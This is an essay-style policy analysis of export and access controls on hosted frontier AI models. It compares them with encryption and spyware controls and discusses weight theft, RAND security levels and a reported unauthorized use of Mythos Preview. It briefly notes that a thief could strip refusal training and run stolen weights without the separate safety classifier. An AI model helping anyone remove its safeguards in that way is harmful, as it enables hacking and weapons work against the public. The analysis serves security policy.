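Critics of controls on software often cite encryption. For much of the 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, and companies could not freely sell it abroad. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how the knowledge spread anyway, through academic papers and open-source programs, while industry lobbied against the rules. By 2000 the government had largely dismantled the rules. People usually conclude that export controls work poorly on anything that can be copied for almost nothing.

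Spyware is a more recent example. In 2013, dozens of countries agreed to add it to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and on technology with both civilian and military uses. According to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026), some countries never joined and others enforced the rules loosely, so spyware companies set up subsidiaries where the rules were weaker. When Israel restricted exports, the Israeli firm QuaDream reached European customers through a subsidiary outside Israel.

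OpenAI and Google have legally supplied hosted AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, even though the Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military. The Atlantic Council article argues that controls on frontier models should follow owners, resellers and key staff instead of company names and countries.

The comparison with spyware is weaker than it looks, because spyware sellers moved abroad to escape the rules, while Anthropic stayed and obeyed the same day. With hosted AI, the customers are the ones who hide. Anthropic shut out everybody because it was hard to shut out only the customers it needed to exclude.

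The more important difference from encryption is that a hosted model computes each new answer on the developer's servers, so the developer can stop providing answers. American officials could not get an encryption program back once a copy was in Moscow. Woodward and Rogoyski make the same distinction between Cold War controls, which restricted machines and blueprints, and the June order, which restricted a running service. Customers still keep whatever they have already received, including any exploits or training data.

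This seems a good reply to the encryption argument, as long as the weights stay with the developer. But the threat of losing access can lead other countries to find alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski point to satellite navigation, where the United States could deny other countries its GPS signal. Europe and China built their own systems and Russia revived an old one, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars, even though Europe was an ally. After the June order, some European lawmakers called American control over access a "kill switch", according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. If such orders push foreign users toward open-weight models, which nobody can switch off, later orders will affect fewer users.

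### If someone had already stolen the model

If a foreign intelligence service had copied the weights on June 10, the order two days later would not have stopped it from using the model. Anthropic's customers would still have lost access for almost three weeks. They included the Glasswing partners, who were using the model to find flaws before attackers did. The approved American partners had to wait at least two weeks.

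The new classifier would not have hindered the thief either, because it is a separate program from the model's weights and the thief could run the model without it. It would also have mattered little which of the two models the thief took. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so someone who stole the heavily guarded public version and trained away its refusals would have roughly the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for a few trusted partners.

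A stolen model is in the same position as the encryption program on the disk in Moscow, so for uses that need only a few servers, preventing the theft matters more than any other control.

### How well the laboratories guard their weights

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defined a security level to match each.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
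|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The laboratories do not publish their levels, so outsiders can only make informed guesses. In May 2025, Thiergart (2025) guessed in *Security* that most leading laboratories were just finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of level 4 and some much lower. Thiergart helps lead a task force that works with the industry on level 5. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after April 2026, puts the companies at roughly level 3. If both are right, the laboratories moved up roughly one level in a year, while their models improved much more.

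Even level 3 may be too high a rating. The same article describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, when an unauthorized group used Mythos Preview on the day Project Glasswing began. The group did not take the weights, but Anthropic was withholding the model from the public because of what it could do. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, from August 2025, had already questioned the companies' assurances. It points out that they relied on security to keep dangerous models away from extremists, though some did not even claim to be safe from hacker groups.

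Level 3 and chip controls are both weakest against major states, which are also the thieves best placed to use a stolen model for elite hacking or weapons design. A criminal gang may be unable to steal the weights and would struggle to get three servers, but a major state can probably do both.

Reaching level 5 would be hard. Thiergart's task force, with about 40 people from across the industry, wanted American laboratories to be able to reach it within three years, by 2028. Thiergart doubted that companies could do it without the government, and left open whether a company could keep serving customers under such tight security, since a model that answers hundreds of millions of people has to be connected to the internet in some way. RAND was more hopeful, because most users need only a model's answers and not its weights, so a laboratory can keep the weights behind an interface that makes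 them difficult to copy.

The public may not learn when these defenses fail. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. So although no theft of a leading laboratory's current weights is known, that is only weak evidence that none has happened.

### After a theft

Defenders' remaining options depend on how the thief wants to use the model. Against hacking, they can patch faster and fix ordinary weaknesses such as default passwords, which Woodward and Rogoyski say AI-run campaigns have relied on so far. These measures will not stop a unit that uses a stolen model to find unknown flaws.

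Defenders can use models too. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and developers patched it before anyone exploited it. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite an IBM finding that organizations making extensive use of AI and automation in security save more than $2 million per breach on average, though these organizations probably have better security in other ways. Hospitals and small agencies with old equipment and few staff will benefit least.

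A government that discovers a theft should therefore usually give defenders more access to the same model, and quickly. Repeating the June order would reduce their access. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts made a similar point that month when they asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, although no one had stolen the model in that case.

Governments can still control the materials and facilities needed for nuclear weapons, since export licenses for enrichment equipment work as well after the model is stolen as before. Biological weapons are harder to contain this way. Suppliers can check who orders dangerous pathogens or genetic material, but the quantities are small and ordinary laboratories have much of the equipment.

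The best protection against intelligence analysis is to encrypt messages and delete old archives, so that the model has less to read. The developer can do little about a competitor who wants to study the model, because the competitor's engineers will keep what they have learned. It can only guard its next model better and hope that the stolen one soon goes out of date.
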